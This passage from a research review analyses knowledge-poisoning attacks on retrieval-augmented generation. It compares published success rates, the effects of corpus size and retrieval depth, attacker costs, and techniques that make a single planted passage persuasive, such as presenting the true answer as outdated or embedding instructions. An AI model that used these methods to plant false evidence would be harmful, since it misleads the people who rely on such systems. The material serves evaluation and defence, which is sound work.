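This formula gives the range mentioned earlier, 92% to 99%, for 97 successes out of 100. The range for 48 successes is wider, about 38% to 58%.

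Small differences between attacks are therefore weak evidence that one is better. If two attacks each succeed about half the time on separate sets of 100 questions, a gap of less than about 14 points could easily be chance. Testing both attacks on the same questions helps, because only the questions on which their results differ affect the comparison. Suppose that, on the same 100 questions, attack A succeeds on eight where B fails, and B succeeds on two where A fails. A leads by six points, but if the attacks were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time.

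These calculations treat the questions as independent. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, groups of ten questions share a set of planted passages, so the researchers resampled whole groups to calculate intervals for the effects of defences. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* averages ten repetitions of each experiment. This reduces the effect of randomness in the model's answers, but it reduces the uncertainty from the choice of questions only if each run draws new ones. Using single runs, *ToxicRAG* reports leads of 0 to 11 points over the strongest rival attack and does not claim that they are statistically significant.

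### Questions, target answers and prompts

Closed-ended questions are easy to score because the answer is usually a name, a number or a date. They may also be easy to attack, since a planted passage can state the whole false answer in one sentence. Success rates on them may not apply to requests for advice or a summary, which have no single right answer.

The mix of questions can also affect the success rate. Wang and colleagues classified Zou and colleagues' questions and found that 54 of the 100 from MS MARCO concern facts that change over time, compared with 18 of those from Natural Questions. Wang and colleagues' own attack presents the false answer as a recent development. On MS MARCO, it succeeded for 79% of the questions about changeable facts and about half of the others. On HotpotQA, the type of question made almost no difference.

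Some target answers are also easier to induce than others because they are more plausible. Wang and colleagues let each attack generate its own target answers, so their comparisons may partly reflect which attack chose easier ones. *ToxicRAG* recommends using the same target answer for every attack on a question, but its own runs may not have used the same questions for each attack.

The prompt may affect both the attack and the scoring. Zou and colleagues told the model to be brief, which suits substring matching because short answers rarely discuss more than one possibility. They also told it to answer from the retrieved passages, which discourages it from using its own knowledge to reject a false claim.

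Wang and colleagues also tested AstuteRAG, a method that asks the model what it already knows and reconciles this with the passages. With AstuteRAG, accuracy on Natural Questions without an attack rose from 60–77% to about 89%, and the inclusive success rate of a single PoisonedRAG passage fell from 50–71% to 3–11%. AstuteRAG changes more than the prompt, so these results don't isolate the effect of the instruction, but they suggest that the published rates depend heavily on whether the system draws on the model's own knowledge.

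### What a comparable report must state

- The scoring rule, including how it treats answers that give both claims, and how well it agrees with people on hedged answers
- The number of answers in each of the five outcomes, with and without the attack
- The denominator, and the retrieval hit rate if the denominator excludes retrieval failures
- The number of questions, how the researchers chose them, and a confidence interval
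- Whether every attack used the same questions and target answers
- The model version and what the prompt tells the model to do with the passages
- The poison budget, retrieval depth and corpus size

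## Why a larger corpus does not raise the cost

A retriever returns the same number of passages whether the five planted ones are among 2.7 million texts or 27 million. A planted passage competes only with texts that score about as well as it does, and most of the texts that a larger corpus adds are about other subjects.

### The ranking argument

The system retrieves a planted passage if fewer than k other passages score above it. Leaving other planted passages aside, suppose the corpus holds n genuine texts and a share p of them outscore the planted one. The number ahead of it is then n × p. This seems to grow with the corpus, but p can change too. It helps to split the expected number into two parts:

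expected number ahead = (on-topic texts × share of them that score higher) + (off-topic texts × share of them that score higher)

If off-topic texts almost never score higher, the second part is close to zero. Adding more off-topic texts then raises n but lowers p in proportion.

For example, a corpus of 2 million texts might contain 12 passages on the target question, one of which outscores the planted passage. The planted passage then ranks second, and its share of the corpus, p, is 1 in 2 million. If the corpus gains 18 million texts on other subjects, p falls to 1 in 20 million, but the planted passage still ranks second. More writing on the target question, however, can lower its rank. If the number of on-topic passages grows tenfold, to 120, and 10 of them score higher, the planted passage ranks eleventh and drops out of the top five, whether the whole corpus holds 2 million texts or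 20 million.

The average number of passages ranked above the planted one can hide how often it reaches the top five. If half the target questions have no passage ranked above it and the other half have 20, the average is 10, but the planted passage still reaches the top five for half the questions.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* found that the number of documents needed to poison a model's training data also hardly depends on the amount of clean data. The proposed explanation is different, because a model in training has to learn the behaviour over a number of updates on poisoned examples, while a planted passage only has to outrank competing passages when someone asks the question.

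### How often off-topic text gets in the way

The ranking argument holds only if an extremely small share of off-topic texts rank above the planted passage. In a corpus of 20 million texts, a share of one in a million would put 20 texts ahead of it.

Reimers and Gurevych (2020), in *The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes*, ran a test that bears on this. They took the passages marked as relevant to 6,980 MS MARCO questions and added strings of random letters. With 100,000 strings, at least one outscored the relevant passage for 2.1% of questions. With 100 million strings, the figure was 7.0%. (These are the results for their best retriever. BM25, a standard keyword method, never ranked a random string first.)

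They also give a formula for the chance that at least one irrelevant text scores higher than the relevant passage, if each of the n − 1 other texts does so independently with probability p:

1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)

If every question had the same p, a rate of 2.1% at 100,000 strings would imply almost 100% at 100 million. The measured rate is only 7%, probably because p varies greatly between questions. The embeddings of the random strings cluster in one region, so the strings mainly affect questions whose embeddings lie nearby, and adding more strings has little effect on the others.

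The risk should be smaller than 7% for a planted passage, because one text ranked above it is not enough to push it out of the top five, and a passage that repeats the question will often outscore an ordinary relevant one. But random letters are an extreme kind of off-topic text, and real sentences may come closer to the question. When Reimers and Gurevych tested the retriever by Karpukhin and colleagues with nonsense paragraphs under real Wikipedia titles, the rate reached 12% at 100 million texts, although some of those titles may have matched the question's subject.

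Real passages had a much larger effect. Reimers and Gurevych also started with the relevant passages and added randomly chosen MS MARCO passages until the index held all 8.8 million. They scored the retriever by averaging 1/rank for the relevant passage, scaled so that 100 means it always came first. The score fell from 91 with 10,000 texts to 29 with 8.8 million. This drop does not isolate the effect of size, because a random sample of the web includes passages on the question's own subject, so on-topic text grew along with the corpus. Some of the passages that ranked above the labelled one were also probably good answers that nobody had labelled as relevant.

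*As We May Search* (2026) reports a milder version of the same pattern. As its corpus grew from 1,000 to 100,000 documents, a standard measure of ranking quality fell from 0.99 to 0.91. The retriever still found over 90% of the relevant documents in its top ten at every size below 100,000, but ranked them less precisely as more plausible distractors appeared.

### The same questions in 21 million passages

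Zou and colleagues repeated their attack on a larger corpus of 21,015,324 Wikipedia passages. They reused the target questions from all three question sets and kept the same poison budget and retrieval depth. The table compares the black-box results on this corpus with those on each set's own corpus.

| Question set | Size of own corpus | Attack success, own corpus | Attack success, 21 million | Planted share of top five, own corpus | Planted share of top five, 21 million |
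|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 97% | 95% | 96% | 95% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MS MARCO | 8.8 million | 91% | 94% | 89% | 95% |

The new corpus was almost eight times the size of the one for Natural Questions, and the success rate on that set fell by two points. It rose slightly on the other two sets. With 100 questions in each set, all three differences could easily be due to chance.

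However, the corpora differ in content as well as size. This matters most for MS MARCO, whose corpus comes from the web and whose questions include what a lipid panel costs and how much a ballet dancer earns. Wikipedia may well contain fewer answers to such questions than the web pages did, which would explain why planted passages took a larger share of the top five in the larger corpus. The comparison is cleaner for Natural Questions and HotpotQA because both corpora come from Wikipedia, but they are still different collections.

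The test is also not very sensitive. The attack plants five passages for five places and starts with 96% to 100% of them, so a few more competing genuine passages would barely change the result. An attack with a single planted passage has less margin for losing a place.

### Growing one corpus in steps

Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, planted one passage for each of 3,452 questions from Natural Questions and varied the corpus size from 100,000 to 21 million passages. The attack uses the retriever's parameters, and a language model judged whether each answer endorsed the false claim. The hit rate here is the share of target questions whose planted passage reached the top ten.

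| Corpus size | Planted share of corpus | Hit rate, top ten | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.45% | 86.4% | 59.8% |
| 361,000 | 0.96% | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| 1 million | 0.35% | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| 5 million | 0.069% | 79.3% | 49.1% |
| 10 million | 0.035% | 77.8% | 46.2% |
| 21 million | 0.016% | 74.2% | 41.5% |

The decline is real, since sampling error in the last three rows is only about 2 to 2.5 points, but it is slow. Each tenfold increase in corpus size lowered retrieval by roughly five points and attack success by roughly eight. The success rate fell by less than a third even though the planted share of the corpus shrank by a factor of about 210.

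Even this decline may not be due to size alone. Qian tried to keep the ratio of questions to relevant passages roughly constant, but filled the larger corpora with samples from across Wikipedia's categories. These samples would have added more text close to the target questions, and the largest corpus was as big as the full collection they came from. On the other hand, the decline might have been steeper if the smaller corpora had been easier. The 361,000-passage corpus already included about 109,000 passages that either answered questions from the set or were near misses, which means that many of the strongest competing passages were present from the start.

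Attack success fell faster than the hit rate. Qian suggests this is because genuine passages dilute the planted one's influence even when the system retrieves it. Another possible reason is that the language model received only the top five passages, while the hit rate counts the top ten. A planted passage that slipped from fourth place to eighth would still count as retrieved but would not reach the model.

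*ToxicRAG* comes closer to holding the relevant content fixed. For 100 HotpotQA questions, the researchers kept the passages labelled as relevant and added random background text to build corpora of 1,000, 5,000, 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 documents. Their attack's success rate varied less with corpus size than that of CorruptRAG-AS, an earlier single-passage attack, so the effect of size may depend partly on how the passage is written. This evidence is weak because each data point comes from a single run. The largest corpus was also only about 2% of the full HotpotQA collection, so the random background would have contained only a small part of the other text related to each question.

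The main results in *ToxicRAG* come from much smaller corpora. Its Natural Questions tests indexed 115 to 127 genuine passages alongside 100 planted ones. Planted passages filled 47% of the top five places, an average of more than two per question, although the attacker had written only one for each question. The others must have been written for different questions and retrieved because the corpus contained so few other passages. We therefore cannot extrapolate between a corpus of a few hundred texts and one of millions in either direction.

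### Adding text about the question

The reverse experiment leaves the size of the corpus almost unchanged and adds text on the target questions. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* did this for 100 target questions from each set, using GPT-4o-mini to write either 5 or 30 texts supporting the correct answer to each question. For Natural Questions, this enlarged the corpus by 500 texts (0.02%) or 3,000 texts (0.11%). The table shows the success rate of the black-box PoisonedRAG attack, with the planted share of the top five in brackets.

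| Question set | Original corpus | 5 correct texts added per question | 30 correct texts added per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 62% (96%) | 11% (48%) | 3% (19%) |
| HotpotQA | 81% (100%) | 20% (50%) | 5% (18%) |
| MS MARCO | 81% (93%) | 30% (57%) | 8% (27%) |

(The starting rates are lower than Zou and colleagues', partly because GPT-4o-mini also wrote the planted claims. When GPT-4.1 wrote them, the rate on Natural Questions was 84%.)

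Moving the target questions to a corpus with 18 million more passages had lowered the attack's success rate on Natural Questions by two points, while adding 500 well-aimed texts lowered it by 51. This is the strongest evidence that relevant text matters and corpus size doesn't, but it exaggerates the effect of ordinary text. The researchers put the target question at the start of every added text, the same technique that helps planted passages rank highly. A typical genuine passage would score lower and displace fewer planted passages. An operator also rarely knows which questions an attacker will choose. And because the added texts all state the correct answer, they weaken the attack both by taking places in the top five and by contradicting any planted passages that remain.

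### Approximate search

The ranking argument assumes that the retriever compares the question with every passage. This exact search gets slower as the corpus grows. In *As We May Search*, a typical search took 9 milliseconds with 1,000 documents and 41 milliseconds with a million. Large systems therefore often use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which examines only part of the corpus and can miss a passage that belongs in the top k. In principle, such misses could make planted passages harder to retrieve in large corpora.

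*Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026) studied an attack on systems that use HNSW, a common approximate index. HNSW links each passage to similar ones and searches by following the links towards the question. Its search budget controls how many candidates it examines. Retrieval improved with a larger budget and then levelled off, while the number of links per passage mattered less. A system with a very small budget may therefore miss some planted passages, but it would miss genuine ones for the same reason. An operator who wants good answers has to set the budget high enough to find the best matches, which include any successful planted passage.

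### What does raise the cost

The attacker's total work grows in proportion to the number of target questions. Planting five passages for each of 10,000 questions takes 50,000 passages. At the rate Zou and colleagues measured on Natural Questions, writing the claims would take about 81,000 requests to GPT-4. Tailoring all the passages to a known retriever would add 15 days of computing time, although an attacker could spread this over many machines. Qian's more elaborate method needs 15 minutes per passage, or more than 100 days for 10,000 questions with one passage each.

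The price per question is modest. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* estimates that running the black-box attack on its 100 questions from Natural Questions would cost about $10 with GPT-4o-mini, $96 with GPT-4.1 and $390 with GPT-4, or between 10 cents and $3.90 per question. In a larger attack, getting tens of thousands of texts into the corpus unnoticed might be harder than writing them.

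In practice, one set of planted passages covers several wordings of the same question, so the number of passages an attacker needs does not grow in proportion to the number of wordings. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword each target question five times and left the planted passages unchanged. The black-box attack's success rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. On HotpotQA, the top five retrieved passages were still all planted ones.

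Other tests found a larger loss. Qian's attack succeeded for 57.5% of questions as originally worded, but for only 38.9% when the system also had to give the false answer to three rewordings, a stricter test because a single failure counts against the attack. *POISONCRAFT* (2025) reports that PoisonedRAG loses much of its effect when the attacker cannot copy the target question, and *Confundo* argues that varied wording is one reason earlier attacks work less well in practice than their published results suggest. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* found that attacks also became less effective when a system rewrote each question to take account of the preceding dialogue, because the planted passages matched the original question and not the rewritten one.

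An attacker may be able to use the same planted documents for many related questions. The attack in *Poisoning the Neighborhood* targets a whole topic instead of a list of questions. When only 20 of its planted documents remained in the corpus, they still reached the results for a large share of the topic's questions. The number of possible questions may therefore matter less than M × N suggests for an attacker who wants to influence everything a system says about one subject.

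## Success by number of passages planted and number retrieved

The share of the model's evidence that can be false depends on how many passages the attacker plants for a question (N) and how many passages the operator has the model read (k). Five planted passages can make up all of the evidence when k is 5, half of it when k is 10, and a tenth when k is 50.

### From one planted passage to five

Zou and colleagues ran a controlled test in which the model always read five passages. They varied the number of randomly chosen planted passages from one to five and filled the remaining places with genuine passages. The table gives the flip rates for black-box passages, with the gain over the previous column in brackets.

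| Question set | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 48% | 76% (+28) | 84% (+8) | 90% (+6) | 100% (+10) |
| HotpotQA | 54% | 64% (+10) | 78% (+14) | 88% (+10) | 100% (+12) |
| MS MARCO | 44% | 65% (+21) | 84% (+19) | 93% (+9) | 99% (+6) |

A single planted passage produced the target answer for about half the questions. Averaged over the three question sets, the second passage added 20 percentage points, the third 14, the fourth 8 and the fifth 9. With 100 questions per set, the differences between the smaller gains could easily be due to chance. Success did not visibly jump at three of five passages, where planted passages become the majority. Success with white-box passages rose similarly, from 35–51% with one passage to 93–97% with five.

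Returns would fall even if planted passages did not reinforce each other at all. If each one independently had the same chance f(1) of producing the target answer, the flip rate for m passages would be:

f(m) = 1 − (1 − f(1))^m

For Natural Questions, the formula predicts 48%, 73%, 86%, 93% and 96%, all within four points of the measured rates. It does almost as well on MS MARCO. But on HotpotQA it predicts 79% for two passages and 90% for three, well above the measured 64% and 78%. Perhaps some HotpotQA answers are much harder to flip than others, so a second passage tends to fail where the first did. The formula also doesn't account for each planted passage removing a genuine one, so a good fit does not show that it describes the mechanism.

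*Prevented is Not Protected* compared one planted passage with five on newer models, also with five retrieved passages. These are substring-matching rates.

| Model | Question set | None planted | One planted | Five planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | HotpotQA | 17% | 60% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | HotpotQA | 8% | 57% | 95% |
| Mistral-7B | HotpotQA | 19% | 80% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | Natural Questions | 5% | 72% | 98% |

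The first planted passage raised the success rate by 43 to 67 points. The next four together added 20 to 38 points, or about 5 to 10 points each on average. The extra passages appear to matter more under the stricter judge described earlier, which counted more than twice as many successes for Llama-3-8B on HotpotQA with five planted passages as with one. When genuine evidence is present, a model may mention the false answer without adopting it.

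*DenialRAG* tested eight models, including more recent commercial ones, with a single PoisonedRAG passage planted per question as a baseline for its own attack. It used only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack. The baseline's success rate averaged 51% on Natural Questions, 56% on HotpotQA and 39% on MS MARCO, close to the 48%, 54% and 44% in the controlled test. GPT-4o was the most resistant model (25% to 44%) and Mistral-7B the least (61% to 73%). The newer GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 both gave the target answer more often than GPT-4o on all three sets.

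### From flip rates to attack success

The formula given earlier, ASR = Σ P(m) × f(m), turns these flip rates into a prediction for the full attack. Suppose that all five planted passages reach the top five for 90% of Natural Questions, and only three do for the other 10%. This split is invented, but it gives the average of 4.8 planted passages per question that Zou and colleagues measured. The prediction is:

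0.90 × 100% + 0.10 × 84% = 98.4%

The observed rate was 97%. On MS MARCO, where the system retrieved about 4.45 planted passages on average, predictions range from 88% to 96% depending on the split, and the observed rate was 91%. The controlled flip rates therefore seem to carry over to the full attack, at least when the system retrieves most of the planted passages.

The formula also shows that planting more passages protects against poor retrieval. If each planted passage had an independent 80% chance of reaching the top five, one passage would succeed for 38% of Natural Questions (0.80 × 48%), and five would succeed for a predicted 91%. The real benefit would probably be smaller, since passages written for the same question tend to rank well or badly together.

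### Planting more passages

When Zou and colleagues kept the number of retrieved passages (k) at five and varied the number planted (N), success rose until N reached five and then levelled off. The model receives only five passages, so a sixth planted passage must displace another planted one or one of the few genuine ones left. Extra planted passages can therefore make up for others that rank badly, but they can't raise the number the model receives once all five are planted.

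Success can also level off because there is little accuracy left to lose. *RAG Safety* (2025) studied systems that retrieve from a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triples of two entities and the relation between them. Planting more false triples per target answer strengthened the attack, but going beyond four made little difference. By that point, one of the systems already failed to produce most of the exactly correct answers. More planted triples may also make an attack easier to detect.

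Even when k exceeds N, planted passages can take the best places. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, planted five documents for each of 623 scientific and medical queries. They then measured nDCG@10, a score for the top ten results that gives more credit to relevant documents near the top. It fell by 40% to 62% across several classical, non-neural retrievers. For comparison, if a query has one relevant document and it drops from first place to sixth, it loses 64% of its score:

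1 − 1/log₂(7) = 0.64

A drop this large suggests that many planted documents ranked above the genuine ones. Sung and colleagues did not test how this affected a language model's answers.

### Retrieving more as a defence

An operator can retrieve more passages (k) than the attacker planted (N), which guarantees at least k − N genuine passages. Zou and colleagues call this defence knowledge expansion. With five planted passages, raising k from five to 50 cut the success rate on HotpotQA questions from 99% to 41% for their black-box attack and from 94% to 43% for their white-box attack. False text still produced many false answers when it made up only about a tenth of the context. Planted passages may not account for all of these, since models sometimes give the target answer even with a clean corpus.

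The attacker can respond by planting more passages. Success at k = 50 rose again as Zou and colleagues increased N. Filling all 50 places takes at least 50 passages per question, which would cost roughly $1 to $39 at the prices estimated earlier for Natural Questions. The operator has to pay for a longer context on every question, including those nobody is attacking.

How well the defence works also depends on the questions. In *Token-Level Precise Attack on RAG*, Li, Zhang and Zhang (2026) planted five passages per question, raised k from 5 to 15, and used GPT-4o to write the answers. Their attack is meant to prevent the correct answer, so they measured exact-match accuracy. The table shows their results for black-box passages.

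| Question set | Accuracy without attack | Attack, k = 5 | Attack, k = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 82% | 65% | 74% |
| TriviaQA | 97% | 56% | 89% |
| PopQA | 92% | 28% | 34% |

The extra ten passages recovered 80% of the lost accuracy on TriviaQA, about half on Natural Questions and only 9% on PopQA. GPT-4o could answer 94% of the TriviaQA questions without any passages, so it may have needed only a little genuine evidence to return to the right answer. PopQA's questions cover specific facts about people, places and works, some of them obscure, so further passages on the same subject may be scarce or may not contain the fact. The white-box results were similar for TriviaQA, but accuracy on PopQA recovered more, from 15% to 42%.

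Extra passages help only if they contain useful evidence, and the most relevant ones usually rank near the top. Retrieving 15 passages instead of 5 should therefore add more useful evidence per extra passage than retrieving 50 instead of 40. The model matters too. In the ten-passage test by Jiao and colleagues, GPT-4o's 30% on HotpotQA was lower than PaLM 2's 41% at k = 50, although the planted share of the context was five times as large for GPT-4o.

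A larger k can also interfere with other defences. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) tested a detector with five planted passages at k = 5, 10 and 20. The detection rate rose from 88% at k = 5 to 99% at both larger values, but the false-positive rate rose from 13% to 58% and then 85%. The time per question also rose from about 4 seconds to 50. An operator using such a detector would have to recalibrate it before increasing k.

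### Two opposite effects of depth

Retrieving more passages makes it more likely that a planted passage reaches the model, but also gives it more genuine text to compete with. For a single planted passage, and ignoring false answers that occur without it, the formula becomes:

ASR(k) = P(k) × f(k)

P(k) is the chance that the passage is in the top k, and f(k) is the flip rate when it is one of k passages. P(k) can't fall as k grows, while f(k) usually does. These invented figures show how the balance can change:

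| Retrieval depth | Planted passage in top k | Flip rate if retrieved | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| 5 | 80% | 48% | 38% |
| 20 | 90% | 30% | 27% |

Raising k from 2 to 5 helps the attacker slightly, because the chance of retrieval grows by a third and the flip rate falls by only a fifth. Raising it further to 20 hurts the attacker, because the flip rate falls by more than a third while the chance of retrieval grows by an eighth.

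PoisonedRAG passages usually rank in the top five already, so retrieving more passages can hardly increase their chance of being included. The increase can be larger for a planted passage that ranks lower, for example because the user words the question differently from the attacker. An operator who retrieves more passages to dilute one kind of attack could therefore let in another that previously failed at retrieval.

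### Exposure and answers in 432 configurations

*Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, by Pereira and colleagues, measured both effects at small depths. The researchers tested all 432 combinations of two question sets, three retrievers, three depths (2, 3 and 5), two chunk sizes, two chunk overlaps, two language models and three database arrangements. They used 100 pairs of similar questions from HotpotQA and MS MARCO, and planted a passage for each question in one or two databases. They used regression to estimate the average effect of each choice.

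The table shows the main effects in percentage points. The paper lists only the five largest effects for each outcome, so "under" marks an unlisted effect, which must be smaller in size than those five but could be positive or negative.

| Change | Planted passage retrieved | Attack success | Correct answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth from 2 to 5 | +9.2 | under 4.4 | under 6.0 | −5.4 |
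| Keyword to dense retriever | −4.0 | −7.3 | +9.8 | −2.5 |
| Keyword to graph retriever | −17.0 | −14.3 | +6.5 | +7.8 |
| Adding a clean second database | under 4.0 | −4.4 | +6.0 | under 2.5 |
| Poisoning the second database too | under 4.0 | +6.2 | −6.6 | under 2.5 |

Raising k from 2 to 5 exposed the model to a planted passage on about nine more questions in every 100, but attack success changed by less than half as much. The increase in k also reduced abstentions by 5.4 points. Because every response is false, correct or an abstention, false and correct answers together must have risen by 5.4 points. The limits in the table put the change in attack success between a fall of 0.6 points and a rise of 4.4, so correct answers rose by 1 to 6 points.

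Results varied considerably around these averages. When the researchers included interactions in the analysis, the combination of question set, retriever and retrieval depth had one of the strongest effects on attack success. Retrieving more passages often helped the attack when the retriever was weak. On HotpotQA, a planted passage almost always reached the model at the larger depths. On MS MARCO, the dense and graph retrievers ranked genuine passages higher relative to planted ones, which limited the damage from retrieving more.

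The choice of retriever had a larger effect than depth. The keyword retriever, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the question, and the planted passages were written to repeat those words. A dense retriever reduced exposure by only 4 points but attack success by 7, probably because it also found better genuine evidence to counter the planted passage. The graph retriever, which follows links between related documents, reduced success by 14 points, but more than half of that reduction came from additional abstentions rather than correct answers. An attack written for a different retriever might change how the retrievers rank.

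The database results show that the balance between planted and genuine text matters. Adding a clean copy of the same dataset lowered attack success by 4.4 points and pushed the planted passage down 1.7 ranks on average. Poisoning that copy as well raised success by 6.2 points. Two poisoned copies therefore raised success by only 1.8 points over a single poisoned database, and lowered correct answers by 0.6 points. This makes sense because duplicating the whole database doubles the genuine passages along with the planted ones.

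Chunk size and overlap made little difference within the ranges tested. The study used k values no higher than five, so it provides little evidence about dilution at larger depths. The effects were published without confidence intervals, so the smallest may not be reliable.

### One or three planted passages among ten

In *RIPRAG*, Xi, Lv and colleagues (2026) studied attacks in which planted passages are a small minority, setting k to ten and planting either one or three passages per question. The table compares PoisonedRAG's black-box passages with their own method, averaged over four language models (GLM4-9B, Qwen3-8B, InternLM2.5-7B and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp) with a basic retriever and a reranker.

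| Question set | PoisonedRAG, one planted | PoisonedRAG, three planted | RIPRAG, one planted | RIPRAG, three planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 35% | 50% | 72% | 67% |
| HotpotQA | 52% | 73% | 83% | 84% |
| MS MARCO | 25% | 45% | 65% | 64% |

PoisonedRAG again had diminishing returns. With one passage, it succeeded for 25% to 52% of questions, and the next two together added 15 to 21 percentage points. RIPRAG succeeded about as often with one passage as with three. Xi and colleagues suggest that RIPRAG's training may have worked less well with three because each training batch covered fewer questions.

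RIPRAG gets its higher rates by training a small language model to write better passages. It repeatedly inserts passages into the system it attacks, asks the target question and trains the model on whether the false answer comes back. This requires much more access than PoisonedRAG does, and a rate limit or a check on new documents could prevent it. The attack otherwise needs few resources, about one hour on a graphics processor, or $0.70 in fees per instance when the target was DeepSeek.

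Some of RIPRAG's passages contain both a false claim and an instruction to give a particular answer. Its success rates therefore partly measure prompt injection and don't show how persuasive a single false statement would be among nine genuine passages. PoisonedRAG's 25% to 52% is a better estimate of that, although the rate varies by model. With one planted passage, DeepSeek gave the target answer to 17% to 43% of questions and InternLM to 35% to 60%.

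Xi and colleagues also varied k, the number of passages retrieved. As k grew, PoisonedRAG's success fell sharply, while RIPRAG's remained high and even rose on MS MARCO. They attribute the difference to dilution, since PoisonedRAG's passages are fixed in advance while RIPRAG adapts its passages to the system. The rise on MS MARCO could also have occurred because some planted passages ranked too low to reach the model at smaller k.

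A more complex retriever, which combined keyword and embedding searches and then reranked the results, did not stop either attack. With one planted passage, PoisonedRAG succeeded for 15% to 59% of questions, depending on the model and question set, and RIPRAG for 49% to 100%.

### The position of the planted passage

If a model gives more weight to passages near the beginning or end of its context, the order of the passages could affect the flip rate. The effect of order is hard to separate from the effect of number because systems often list passages by relevance, so a planted passage that scores well would also come first.

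*DenialRAG* placed its passage, which names the correct answer and rejects it, at each of the five positions and found no steady trend in attack success. This doesn't rule out a position effect in much longer contexts. The attack's success rate on Mistral-7B also stayed between 87% and 93% as k grew, so passages designed to work alone can be much less sensitive to k than PoisonedRAG's.

The order of statements within a passage can matter more. When the researchers moved the rejection of the correct answer to the last sentence, average success across four models fell from 79% to 65% on Natural Questions, from 77% to 68% on HotpotQA and from 70% to 57% on MS MARCO. They suggest that a late rejection gives the model more chance to settle on the correct answer first. PoisonedRAG was less sensitive to order. When Zou and colleagues put the claim before the question part instead of after it, black-box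 success changed by one to three points, well within sampling error.

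## Attacks that plant a single passage

An attacker who plants one passage can't crowd the genuine evidence out of the results. If the system retrieves five passages, at least four come from elsewhere, and some of them may state the correct answer. Some attackers can plant only one, such as someone who can edit a single paragraph of a wiki. Since 2025, several research groups have designed passages to work alone, and most report much higher success rates than an ordinary false passage achieves.

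### An ordinary false passage

The usual baseline is PoisonedRAG's black-box passage, planted once instead of five times. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tested this baseline with k = 5 on 100 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO. The attack succeeded for 52% to 69% of questions on Natural Questions, 60% to 83% on HotpotQA and 55% to 69% on MS MARCO, depending on which of four GPT models wrote the answer. The retriever returned the passage for 97% to 100% of questions, so nearly all the failures happened after the false claim had reached the model. The white-box version, which tailors the passage to the retriever, did better in only three of 12 comparisons.

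The result depends on what the ordinary passage contains. *AdversarialCoT* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also tested a single planted sentence that only stated the target answer. With Qwen2.5-7B, this sentence succeeded on 32% of MS MARCO questions, compared with 58% for a PoisonedRAG passage. The retriever returned both 99% of the time, so the extra supporting text in the PoisonedRAG passage seems to have made the claim more convincing.

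In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) planted an encyclopedia-style false passage that did not repeat the target question. The test used 921 questions from Natural Questions and had GPT-5-mini answer from the top ten retrieved passages. The planted passage reached the top ten for about 61.5% of questions. The attack succeeded for 33% of all questions and for 52% of those where the system retrieved the passage. Korn kept only questions for which a passage labelled as relevant already ranked in the top ten, so the false claim nearly always competed with genuine evidence.

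An ordinary false passage therefore changes the answer about half the time once the model reads it, close to the 44% to 54% that Zou and colleagues found in their controlled test.

### Presenting the correct answer as outdated

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* introduces CorruptRAG, an attack that keeps the repeated question but changes the claim. Its passage mentions the correct answer, states that the sources giving it are out of date, and presents the target answer as current. If the question is who won the first football World Cup, for example, the passage describes Uruguay as an old error and Brazil as the corrected answer.

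The attack has two versions. One uses fixed wording for every question. In the other, a language model rewrites the text as ordinary prose, partly so that the false claim can also affect related questions. The table gives the range of success rates across the same four GPT models.

| Question set | Ordinary passage | CorruptRAG, fixed wording | CorruptRAG, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52–69% | 89–97% | 85–95% |
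| HotpotQA | 60–83% | 84–98% | 89–97% |
| MS MARCO | 55–69% | 85–94% | 86–96% |

One planted passage among five did almost as well as five out of five in the original PoisonedRAG experiment. The retriever returned CorruptRAG's passages slightly less often than the ordinary passage on Natural Questions, so the gain there came from the passages' content. The exact wording mattered little, since removing any one of four key words lowered the success rate by at most six percentage points. Dismissing the correct answer before giving the false one usually worked better than the reverse order.

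The claim of newer information might look like a disguised instruction to the model. The researchers tested this with a detector for instructions in retrieved text. It flagged 83% to 96% of planted instructions but at most 10% of CorruptRAG's passages.

Korn tested the rewritten version independently, with the same target answers as the ordinary passage. It succeeded for 83% of questions, with a 95% confidence interval of 81% to 85%. That is 50 points more than the ordinary passage, and the gain splits into two parts:

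- Retrieval: 33% to 52%, a gain of 19 points, if the ordinary passage had always reached the model and worked equally well on the additional questions
- Wording: 52% to 83%, a gain of 31 points

So about three-fifths of the advantage came from how the passage treats the correct answer. The split is approximate because an ordinary passage might be more or less persuasive on questions where the system failed to retrieve it.

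Unlike PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG requires the attacker to know the correct answer, which is easy to find for a public fact but could be harder to find for a private corpus. The paper suggests asking the target system for the answer beforehand, although its threat model gives the attacker no direct access to the language model. The attack's success rates stayed above 70% even with five correct texts added per question.

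### A chain of evidence with an authority behind it

*One Shot Dominance* (2025) introduces AuthChain, an attack designed partly for questions that combine several facts. The paper gives three reasons why a single false passage tends to fail: models favor answers that appear in several passages, they favor answers that agree with what they learned in training, and a passage that simply repeats the question reads unnaturally.

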